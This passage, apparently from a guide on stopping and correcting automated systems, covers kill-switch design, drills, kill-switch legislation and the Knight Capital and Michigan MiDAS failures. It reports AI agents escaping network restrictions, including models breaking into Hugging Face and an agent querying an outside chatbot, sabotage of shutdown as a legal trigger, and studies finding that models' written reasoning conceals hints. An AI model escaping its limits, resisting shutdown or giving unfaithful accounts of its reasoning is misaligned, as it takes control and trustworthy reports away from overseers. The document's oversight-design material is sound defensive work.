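The technology team searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the reused flag, which now activated the old code, Power Peg, on those servers too. Power Peg had done no harm for nine years only because nothing had activated it. Before restoring an earlier version, an organisation has to check that the systems around it have not changed since that version was last in use.

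Knight had no procedure for such an incident. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

If the losses built up evenly, Knight lost about $10.2 million a minute. A stop after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million and saved about $409 million. The true saving might have been larger, because the failed repair made the later minutes worse and a smaller unwanted holding is usually cheaper to sell.

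An automatic stop could have been much faster. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the trades accumulated, but had not linked it to any automatic control. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. If these positions had built up at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight already shut down some strategies in one of its trading groups automatically when they exceeded their profit and loss limits.

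### What to settle before an emergency

An organisation should write down in advance what will trigger a stop, or it will be discussing the question while the harm accumulates. The retailer could have a separate program compare the refund log with the payment company's records every ten minutes, and pause all automatic refunds if the records show at least five more payments than the log. At 12 duplicates an hour, the difference would reach five after about 25 minutes. The next comparison would come within another ten minutes, so the fault would cost roughly £250 to £350.

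An automatic limit works well here because the evidence is clear and a short pause does little harm. A sudden fall in loan approvals is more ambiguous, so the bank may prefer to let a person decide whether to stop the system. That person needs a deadline. OpenAI set one in August 2026, after several of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to TechSpot, OpenAI must pause the activity if it can't dismiss a possible breach as a false alarm within 30 minutes.

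The following month, a stop took much longer. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions on 20 September and used it to question an outside chatbot. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first question got through, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company as saying this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". People who expect an automatic stop may take its absence as a sign that nothing is seriously wrong, so the instructions should tell them to stop the system themselves if the automatic stop fails.

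More people should have the authority to stop a system than to restart it, as with the bank's evening post. The bank can reserve larger stops for senior staff, provided that one of them is reachable whenever the system is running and the duty analyst may act alone if nobody answers within ten minutes. *Is your business prepared to shut down an AI agent*, a blog post from the IT supplier Acora, warns that several layers of approval cause delay.

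The next choice is how much to stop. If all the duplicate refunds go to one brand of card, the retailer can pause refunds to those cards and continue the rest. If nobody knows the cause, it is safer to pause everything and narrow the stop as evidence comes in. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped only its most advanced models in research clusters where a run could, for example, execute code.

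Pausing the system doesn't recall the instructions it has already sent. Suppose the payment company holds each refund for 30 minutes before paying it, so about 30 are in its queue at any time. The retailer needs a way to freeze that queue and a list of the refunds in it, so that it can release the correct ones, which are most of them, to the customers waiting for them. Similarly, Article 12 of EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately.

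When a system is stopped, something else also has to do its work. With automatic refunds paused, about 60 claims an hour go to the clerks. If four clerks can each decide ten an hour, the backlog grows by 20 an hour, and an eight-hour stop leaves 160 claims. Delaying small refunds is a nuisance, but if a welfare agency halts its payment software the night before payday, some people may be unable to buy food. The agency might do better to repeat last month's payments and correct the differences later.

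Finally, the organisation has to decide who may restart the system and on what evidence. The manager whose targets suffer during a stop shouldn't decide alone whether to restart. Whoever decides should know what caused the fault, or have test results showing that it no longer occurs. Sometimes the organisation shouldn't restart the system at all. OpenAI, for example, decided not to resume training the model that got online in September.

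Restarting can cause a new failure if work has piled up. OpenAI describes an outage that began when an automatic safeguard paused part of the software that assigns computing capacity to its models. Other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took several systems out of service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes. The bank should therefore recheck any letters it held during a stop and release them in small batches.

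### Why stopping an AI agent may not stop its effects

Imagine an AI agent that pays a company's suppliers. At 10:00 it sends £4,000 to a fraudster, starts a program on a rented server to pay the remaining invoices, and asks a second agent to email the suppliers. At 10:05 an accountant stops the first agent. The £4,000 has gone, the program is still paying invoices, and the second agent is still writing emails.

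A program that an agent started may use the same password as the agent and the company's payroll software. Revoking the password would stop the payroll too, but leaving it in place would let the program keep running. Each agent should therefore have its own credentials, and the company should record every program and other agent that an agent starts, so that staff can stop these too.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly recommends using temporary credentials where possible and withdrawing extra access when a task ends, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. An agent whose access expires after an hour can do less damage if somebody forgets to revoke it.

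The NCSC published further interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. It plans to replace this with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that the NCSC tells organisations they should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent's activity immediately. The NCSC also asks them to make the source of an agent's activity easy for others to identify. The victim of a runaway agent may notice the problem before the agent's owner does, and needs to know whom to contact.

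Control Room, which OpenAI announced on 9 November 2026 in response to the September incident, shows one way to build a reliable switch. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every research job has an identification number. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. To stop a job, a monitoring system or a researcher marks its number as terminated, and the software rejects all further requests from that job.

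This design doesn't depend on the job's own code to carry out a stop command. OpenAI's researchers change that code often, so it is a poor place for a safety control. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, model output also stops if Control Room itself breaks down. A switch that works only while its server is running could fail in the same accident as the system it is supposed to stop.

Output can continue for up to 35 seconds after the decision to stop a job, because the software stores recent permissions briefly instead of checking every request. In September, about 162 minutes passed between the agent's first successful question and the manual stop. If Control Room had existed and the employee who acknowledged the alert had ordered a stop at once, the run would have ended after about 16 minutes. But a faster switch would have made little difference if staff had still spent two hours unsure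 whether to use it.

Control Room stops the model, but not necessarily everything the model has started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the underlying research process may keep running, although it can't get more output from the model. The program on the rented server in the invoice example could keep working because it wouldn't need more output. OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how many of those stops were false alarms.

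A company that buys its AI model from a supplier can apply the same principle to actions by sending every payment, email and database request through a gateway that checks whether the agent still has permission. When the accountant withdraws the permission, the gateway refuses requests from the agent and from anything that uses the agent's identity. The gateway can block only requests that pass through it, so the agent must have no other route to the payment system.

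Even then, a stop comes too late to prevent the first harmful action. NCSC chief technology officer Ollie Whitehouse said after the incidents that relying on detection after the fact would not be enough. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out so it can find gaps first.

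### Rehearsing a stop

A stop procedure that looks complete on paper may still fail because one person lacks a password. The retailer can check for such problems by stopping its refund system on a quiet morning, without warning the staff on duty, and measuring what happens. The results below are invented.

| Measure | First drill | What went wrong | Second drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from the order to the halt | 14 minutes | The employee on duty had no access to the switch | 2 minutes |
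| Refunds paid after the halt | 30 | Nobody froze the payment company's queue | 0 |
| Access remaining | One of three keys still worked | An overnight program had its own key | None |
| Time to safe manual working | 3 hours | The clerks had forgotten the old procedure | 45 minutes |

In the first drill, the system approved 14 more refunds after the order to stop, and the payment company paid the 30 already in its queue. If the duplicate-payment fault had been present, about nine of those 44 refunds would have been duplicates, costing £440. In the second drill, the system approved only two refunds after the order, and freezing the queue would have held those as well.

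The remaining key could have done more damage than either delay. The overnight program retries failed payments, so it might have started paying refunds again at midnight, when everybody believed they had stopped. Staff may not spot this from a list of permissions, so they should try to make a small test payment with each key and confirm that the payment company rejects it.

"Safe manual working" also needs a definition, because clerks may be at their desks but deciding claims badly. The retailer could measure the time until the clerks keep up with urgent claims and make no more errors than usual in a sample of their decisions. If they never reach that point, the retailer needs more trained clerks or a simpler fallback.

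The first drill can use a test copy of the system, but a test copy won't have the payment company's real queue or every real key, so at least one drill should involve the live system. One should also take place when the decision owner is unreachable. Staff should practise restarting the system as well. The retailer needs to repeat the drill after it changes its software, its payment company or the people on duty, since any of these changes can stop the switch from working.

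### Reluctance and false stops

Stopping a valuable service has an immediate, visible cost, but nobody can be sure how much harm the shutdown prevented. A manager who stops the system over a false alarm may have to explain the lost sales. If the manager waits and the fault is real, the developers may be blamed instead.

A rough calculation can help. Let *P* be the probability that the alarm is real, *H* the harm per hour if it is, and *W* the cost of stopping the service for an hour. Waiting another hour does *P* × *H* of harm on average, so stopping is better when:

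*P* > *W* / *H*

Suppose pausing refunds makes 60 customers wait each hour and costs the retailer £1 for each of them, or £60 an hour. The duplicate-payment fault costs £600 an hour, so the retailer should pause refunds if the alarm has more than a 10% chance of being real, rather than wait much too long for staff to be sure.

The same reasoning applies to Knight, although disconnecting its router would have hurt genuine customers. The router handled at least 1% of all US share trading. Even if disconnecting it had cost $1 million a minute, a 10% chance of a fault costing $10.2 million a minute would have justified it. The staff who watched the unexplained holdings grow had reason to put the chance above 10%.

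For some services, stopping everything is the wrong response even when the fault is certain. If a bank stops all card payments for an hour, customers and shops might lose £500,000. That would do more harm than a fault that wrongly charges people £20,000 an hour, especially if the bank can refund them. The bank needs a narrower switch, such as one that stops only the faulty type of charge.

False stops are affordable if they are short and rare. If the retailer needs two hours to check and restart the system, each false stop costs £120. With one false stop every 134 days, that is about £330 a year, less than the duplicate-payment fault costs in an hour. The retailer should record the reason for every stop, its cost and whether the fault was real, and adjust the limit using that record rather than memory of the most recent incident.

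Managers can also make it easier for analysts to stop the system. They should judge an analyst's decision by what the analyst knew at the time, and tell analysts this before an emergency. If they criticise one person for a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary, the next person will hesitate.

### Kill switches in law

Financial regulators required automatic stops before AI legislators began discussing them. The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. A broker's chief executive must certify every year that its controls comply. These controls are mainly hard blocks, although the SEC also found that Knight broke the rule by failing to guide its staff's response. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under the rule, without admitting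 or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

In the United States, most 2026 AI proposals target the companies that develop the largest models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) explains that developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and that the Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to do so.

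According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would generally cover a model only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million and the company earns at least $500 million a year from it. Officials could issue an order if, for example, a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, or if its unintended conduct caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The response would have to be proportionate, so officials might first order a company to limit access or disable one capability. The developer would carry out the order, because the government would have no kill switch of its own.

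Fines under the AI Kill Switch Act would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for disobeying an emergency order. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that the government could issue such an order quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He also fears that companies would do only what the law requires and stop competing on safety. The objection about speed is strong for incidents that last minutes, but weaker against the duty to build and maintain a switch, since the company could use the switch without waiting for an order.

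A kill switch may also fail for technical reasons. Stan reports that experts warn that large models run in data centres around the world, in a setup built so that no single failure stops them, and that a developer may not control all of these centres.

Congress had passed no kill-switch bill by late September 2026. That month, Senator Rand Paul blocked Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would leave companies in control of the switch. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Quick action was unlikely, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), because the House was about to leave until after the November elections. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order on 18 September telling state officials to promote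 a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works.

The UK government has been less specific. In October 2026, while its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was in the House of Lords, ministers said they would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objects in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on AI developers.

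The EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems can be stopped, but none of these proposals would give the retailer a way to stop its own refund agent. They could lead to the shutdown of the model that the agent depends on. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials could also require a developer to move its customers to an earlier version of its model, which might decide refund claims differently from the version the retailer tested. The retailer's drills should therefore cover its supplier changing or switching off the model without warning.

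## Reviewing past decisions and correcting them

The bank had already sent 600 letters when it halted its lending system over the faulty income feed, and the halt did not help the people who received them. Someone still has to work out which of the decisions in those letters were wrong, correct them and stop the fault from recurring.

### From the first error to the last correction

The review starts by establishing the period the fault affected. The analyst noticed the fault on Thursday, but the feed had changed on Monday morning. Staff can find the start date by going back through the records until the incomes match applicants' payslips, then checking a few earlier decisions in case the fault was intermittent. The end date is when the last wrong decision took effect, which may be after the halt if letters or payments were still queued.

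Next, the bank lists everyone whose decision falls between those dates, whether or not they complained. It reruns each application with the correct income, using the model and cut-off in force that week. If it used today's model, it couldn't tell whether a different outcome came from the faulty feed or from a later change in lending policy. The bank normally approves about 70% of applications, which would be about 420 of these 600. With the faulty incomes, it approved about 12%, or 72. If those 72 would have qualified anyway, the bank wrongly refused about 348 people.

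A bank that has wrongly refused loans can offer them to those customers on the original terms, without making them apply again. Some customers will have borrowed elsewhere. A person who owes $5,000 for a year at 12% instead of the bank's 8% pays $200 more in interest, and the bank can reimburse that without asking for proof of hardship. Customers need to provide evidence of larger losses, such as a failed flat purchase, but the bank shouldn't delay the simple payments while it waits for that evidence.

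Some corrections would take something away from another person. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) discusses *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 US Supreme Court case. The city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because minority candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates. The court held that before an employer throws out results for this reason, it needs strong evidence that it would be liable for discrimination if it kept them. The court did not object to employers designing a fairer exam beforehand.

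### What to record when the system decides

All of this depends on records that the bank made at the time. For one of the wrong refusals, they might look like this.

| What to record | Entry | What a reviewer learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, as the system received them | Annual income $4,000, from the payroll feed | The feed supplied a monthly figure |
| System version | Lending model 3.2 | Which model to rerun |
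| Rule or score | Score 61%, cut-off 92% | Why the system refused |
| Limits in force | $20,000 ceiling, referral band 90% to 94% | No officer was due to see the case |
| Human action | None | Nobody checked the income |
| Result | Refusal posted Monday, 18:00 | When the decision took effect |

The record of a decision should hold a copy of the inputs, not just a link to the customer's file. If a clerk later corrects the applicant's income to $48,000, a reviewer who follows the link will see only the corrected figure, which doesn't explain the refusal. As with monitoring logs, the system that makes the decisions shouldn't be able to alter these records.

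Organisations should keep a longer record for an AI agent, including its instructions, the documents it read and the reply from each tool, because a web page or database may change within minutes. A version number is of little use if the supplier has withdrawn that version. Before buying a model, an organisation should find out how long it will be able to rerun old cases.

### Why designers have to plan for inspection

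Kroll and colleagues argue that people can inspect automated decisions properly only if the designers made that possible. Publishing a system's source code, the usual demand, doesn't reveal a rule the system has learned from data. The code shows only how the system learns, and some systems change their rule after every decision. Published code also doesn't prove that the organisation used it in a particular case. Auditors who can only vary the inputs and watch the outputs often can't tell what caused a change in the outputs.

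One of the paper's main examples is the US State Department's visa lottery. Suppose a program gives each applicant a random number and the lowest numbers win. Running it again produces different winners, so nobody can tell an honest draw from one that an official repeated until a friend won.

Kroll and colleagues therefore want designers to guarantee four things:

- the system applied the same rule to everyone;
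- the organisation fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whose cases would come up;
- anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision;
- nobody with an interest in the result controlled any random choice.

An organisation can prove that it hasn't changed its rules without making them public. One tool for this is a cryptographic commitment. A tax office, for example, could publish a short digital fingerprint of its rules for choosing audits while keeping the rules secret from tax cheats. A court could later see the rules and check that they produce the same fingerprint, which they wouldn't if anyone had altered them.

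These guarantees establish that a system was consistent, but the paper accepts that a consistent rule can still be a bad one. Robodebt, for example, could have met all four conditions. *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017) replies that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in society rather than the code. That is a good reason to audit results as well, but decisions still need to be reproducible because an auditor who finds a biased pattern needs the records to work out whose decisions to change. A small retailer needs to save its inputs and versions, though it has little need for cryptography.

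### Explanations that an AI system writes afterwards

If the records are sparse and reviewers ask an AI system why it made a decision, its answer may be fluent but have little to do with the cause.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) collects evidence about the reasoning that language models write out before answering. In one experiment, researchers added a hint such as "the answer is C" to a question. Models usually chose that answer and argued for it, but almost never mentioned the hint, even though they would often have answered differently without it. In another, a model was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. Analysis of its internal activity showed that it worked backwards from 4 to find a plausible intermediate step. Some of this evidence comes from models as old as GPT-3.5.

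Newer models explain their decisions more faithfully, but not reliably enough for an appeal to depend on their explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other AI predictors saw a model's answer and predicted what it would decide in a similar case. Seeing the model's explanation as well eliminated 11% to 37% of their errors, so the explanations contained real information. But in 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five to the wrong prediction. For instance, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which contradicted its explanation.

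Mayne and colleagues also found that models' explanations of themselves were more useful than other models' explanations of them, which suggests that models have some self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of this. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both results may be right.

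A reviewer can test a model's explanation without settling that dispute. If an AI model refused a refund and gave a missing receipt as the reason, staff can add a receipt to the recorded claim and run both versions 30 times. If the model refuses just as often with the receipt, its explanation was wrong. Such tests needn't be expensive. In Karvonen and colleagues' study, an AI investigator ran five to 15 of them on each puzzling behaviour, at a total cost of about $1 to $2.

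### Appeals, random audits and targeted audits

Explanations and records help only with the cases that somebody reviews. Suppose a benefits agency's software wrongly stops payments to 1,000 people in a year. If 5% of them appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, the agency corrects 40 decisions and leaves 960 uncorrected. A fairer tribunal would barely help, because 950 wrong decisions would remain even if all 50 appeals succeeded.

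The 40 successes are still useful as evidence. Suppose 32 of them involve people who changed jobs mid-month. The agency searches its records and finds 1,600 such cases, of which 800 are wrong. At £30 a case, this targeted audit costs £48,000 and corrects another 768 decisions. Reviewing all 20,000 decisions would cost £600,000.

That leaves 192 wrong decisions with other causes. A random audit of 500 of the other 18,400 cases would find about five of them. From this, reviewers could estimate that roughly 1% of the 18,400 decisions are still wrong, and the errors they found might help them decide what to search for next.

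| Method | What it finds well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | Errors that hurt people who notice them and have the time to object | Silent victims, and errors in people's favour |
| Random audit | The overall error rate, including causes nobody suspected | Most individual errors, and rare faults |
| Targeted audit | Most errors with a known cause | Errors with any other cause |

Kroll and colleagues point out that people who examine only their own cases can't detect discrimination. A low number of appeals or complaints doesn't show that the decisions are good.

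### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

In Michigan, many people did not know there was a decision to appeal. On 1 October 2013 the state's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect and punish benefit fraud. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how it worked. One contractor had recommended automation partly because staff were reluctant to find people guilty of fraud.

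MiDAS compared benefit claims with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer gave no weekly breakdown, the software spread the wages evenly over 13 weeks, so people could appear to have earned wages in weeks when they had no work. Robodebt averaged annual income in a similar way.

The software then sent a questionnaire asking whether the person had intentionally given false information. It could review claims from as far back as six years, so some questionnaires went to people whose benefits had ended long ago and who had since moved. People who had chosen electronic letters received a general email that told them to check their account but didn't mention fraud. If no answer arrived within 10 days online or 14 days by post, MiDAS recorded intentional fraud. Some answers, including that somebody else had filed the claim, had the same result even when the person denied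 any intent.

The penalty for overpayments of $500 or more was four times the amount overpaid. The agency charged one woman $7,095 for benefits it thought she should not have received, plus a penalty of $28,380. Unpaid debts grew by 1% a month. People had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the debt only after that deadline. The agency then took money from their tax refunds and wages.

It stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015, four months after a group of claimants sued. That did not stop the collections. The agency took $5,983.71 from another claimant between May 2014 and July 2016. In October 2016 it posted a notice that it had reconsidered her case, and the letter came back undelivered, as several earlier ones had. (She later admitted the alleged fraud in a bankruptcy settlement, so the case shows how the agency handled corrections, not that she was innocent.)

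The best-known figure about MiDAS, that it was wrong 93% of the time, comes from an early review of 22,427 cases that reversed 20,965 fraud findings (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, 2017). The final review covered more cases and found a lower error rate. The table uses the figures in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

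| Fraud findings that nobody appealed | Cases | Share the agency reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

Michigan reversed about 44,000 fraud cases, or 70%, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). Another 4,955 cases had gone through appeals, only about 7% of the total.

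A reversal meant that the agency could not support the finding of fraud. In most of these cases, the agency concluded that people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to deceive anyone. They may still have had to repay the benefits, but they did not owe a penalty of four times that amount.

The lower rate for cases with an investigator doesn't prove that people halved the errors, because the agency may have sent them different kinds of case. Staff could also use the same decision rules as the software, and investigators who accepted averaged wages repeated its mistake. Halfway through the review of cases with staff involvement, the agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of those reversals to averaged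 wages.

It was hard to establish afterwards whether a person or the computer had made a decision. MiDAS marked each automatic step with the word "batch", but agency witnesses overlooked or discounted these entries. In one case, an employee entered a man's old answers, and about four hours later a step marked "batch" closed the case as fraud. One official testified to seeing no sign of an automatic decision, and another swore to having decided the case personally. The agency also estimated that only 14.8% of its fraud findings were potentially automatic, although its own review attributed 64% of the unappealed cases to the computer alone. The two figures must rest on different definitions, which is a good reason to define "human action" before recording it.

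Compensation was slow and uneven. In February 2017 the agency settled the first lawsuit by agreeing to review past fraud findings, and by August it was refunding $20.8 million. A separate lawsuit, *Bauserman*, sought damages, but Michigan's Supreme Court limited it to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015. The Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022) sets out a settlement under which the state would pay $20 million. A mediator had used detailed records to work out how many people the system had affected, how much the state had taken and how much it had already refunded.

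A judge gave final approval to the settlement with the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic decisions stopped. About 3,000 people are sharing the money (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). The agency had first estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected (MIRS, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, 2024).

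A third group sued in federal court and had less success. The judge found strong evidence that MiDAS had denied people a fair process, but refused to let the group sue as a class because different faults had affected different people. In 2023 an appeals court granted immunity to the two agency supervisors still in the case. The court reasoned in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw) that the remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money, and that no earlier case had clearly established that this was inadequate. A right of appeal can therefore protect the officials responsible even if few people use it.

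### The right to an explanation in the EU

People can contest a decision much more easily if they know what it was based on. In February 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on how much an organisation has to tell them. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. But the information that the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

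An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and a list of scores covering the six months before and after her own. The EU court instead held that people have a right to an explanation, in a form they can understand, of the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. Organisations must explain even complex systems, but the court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much different personal data would have changed the result.

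If the organisation thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally refused access whenever a trade secret was at risk.

The ruling concerns decisions made solely by automated means under Article 22 of the GDPR, but the kind of explanation it describes would be useful to any lender. The bank could have written, "We used an annual income of $4,000. With an income of $48,000, we would have approved your loan." Many applicants would have spotted the error when they read the letter. The bank has to produce such a statement by rerunning the application with a different income, not by asking a language model to suggest a reason.

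### Turning a finding into a limit, a test or an alarm

After August 2015, only trained staff at the Michigan agency could decide that someone had committed fraud. That change alone would not have been enough, because the agency later reversed many findings made by investigators. The rule about averaged wages also had to change, and during the review the agency reversed findings that relied on an average unless the employer supplied weekly figures.

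An agency in this position could turn each finding into something that works without anyone having to remember it.

| Finding | New limit | Test before release | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and software treated averaged wages as proof | No fraud finding without wages for each week | A claimant who earned everything before losing the job | The same wage in all 13 weeks |
| Silence counted as fraud | No penalty for silence alone | A claimant whose letter comes back | A rise in findings without a reply |
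| Collections continued during the review | No collection while a case is under review | A review that opens the day before a wage deduction | Any payment taken in such a case |

The agency then has to check that the change works. It can rerun the old wrong decisions on the new version, along with a sample of correct ones, in case the new limit also lets real fraud through. It should run the same test on the old version, which ought to fail. If the old version passes, the test can't detect the fault. The agency can also feed a few false records into a test copy to see whether the alarm fires and reaches someone.

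The final check uses live cases. The invented benefits agency handles 1,600 cases a year with a mid-month job change, or about 30 a week, and its software got half of them wrong. If that fault were unchanged, the chance of 20 correct decisions in a row would be about one in a million, so a week of correct decisions is enough to show that the error rate has fallen. Ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 correct decisions in a row, which means checking every such case for about ten weeks.

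Someone outside the team that made the change should decide when to close the finding, and should first ask where else the same fault could occur. Citigroup received a warning about its alerts in 2018, four years before its $444 billion order. The wrong decisions should stay in the permanent set of tests, because a later update or a return to an earlier version can bring the fault back.
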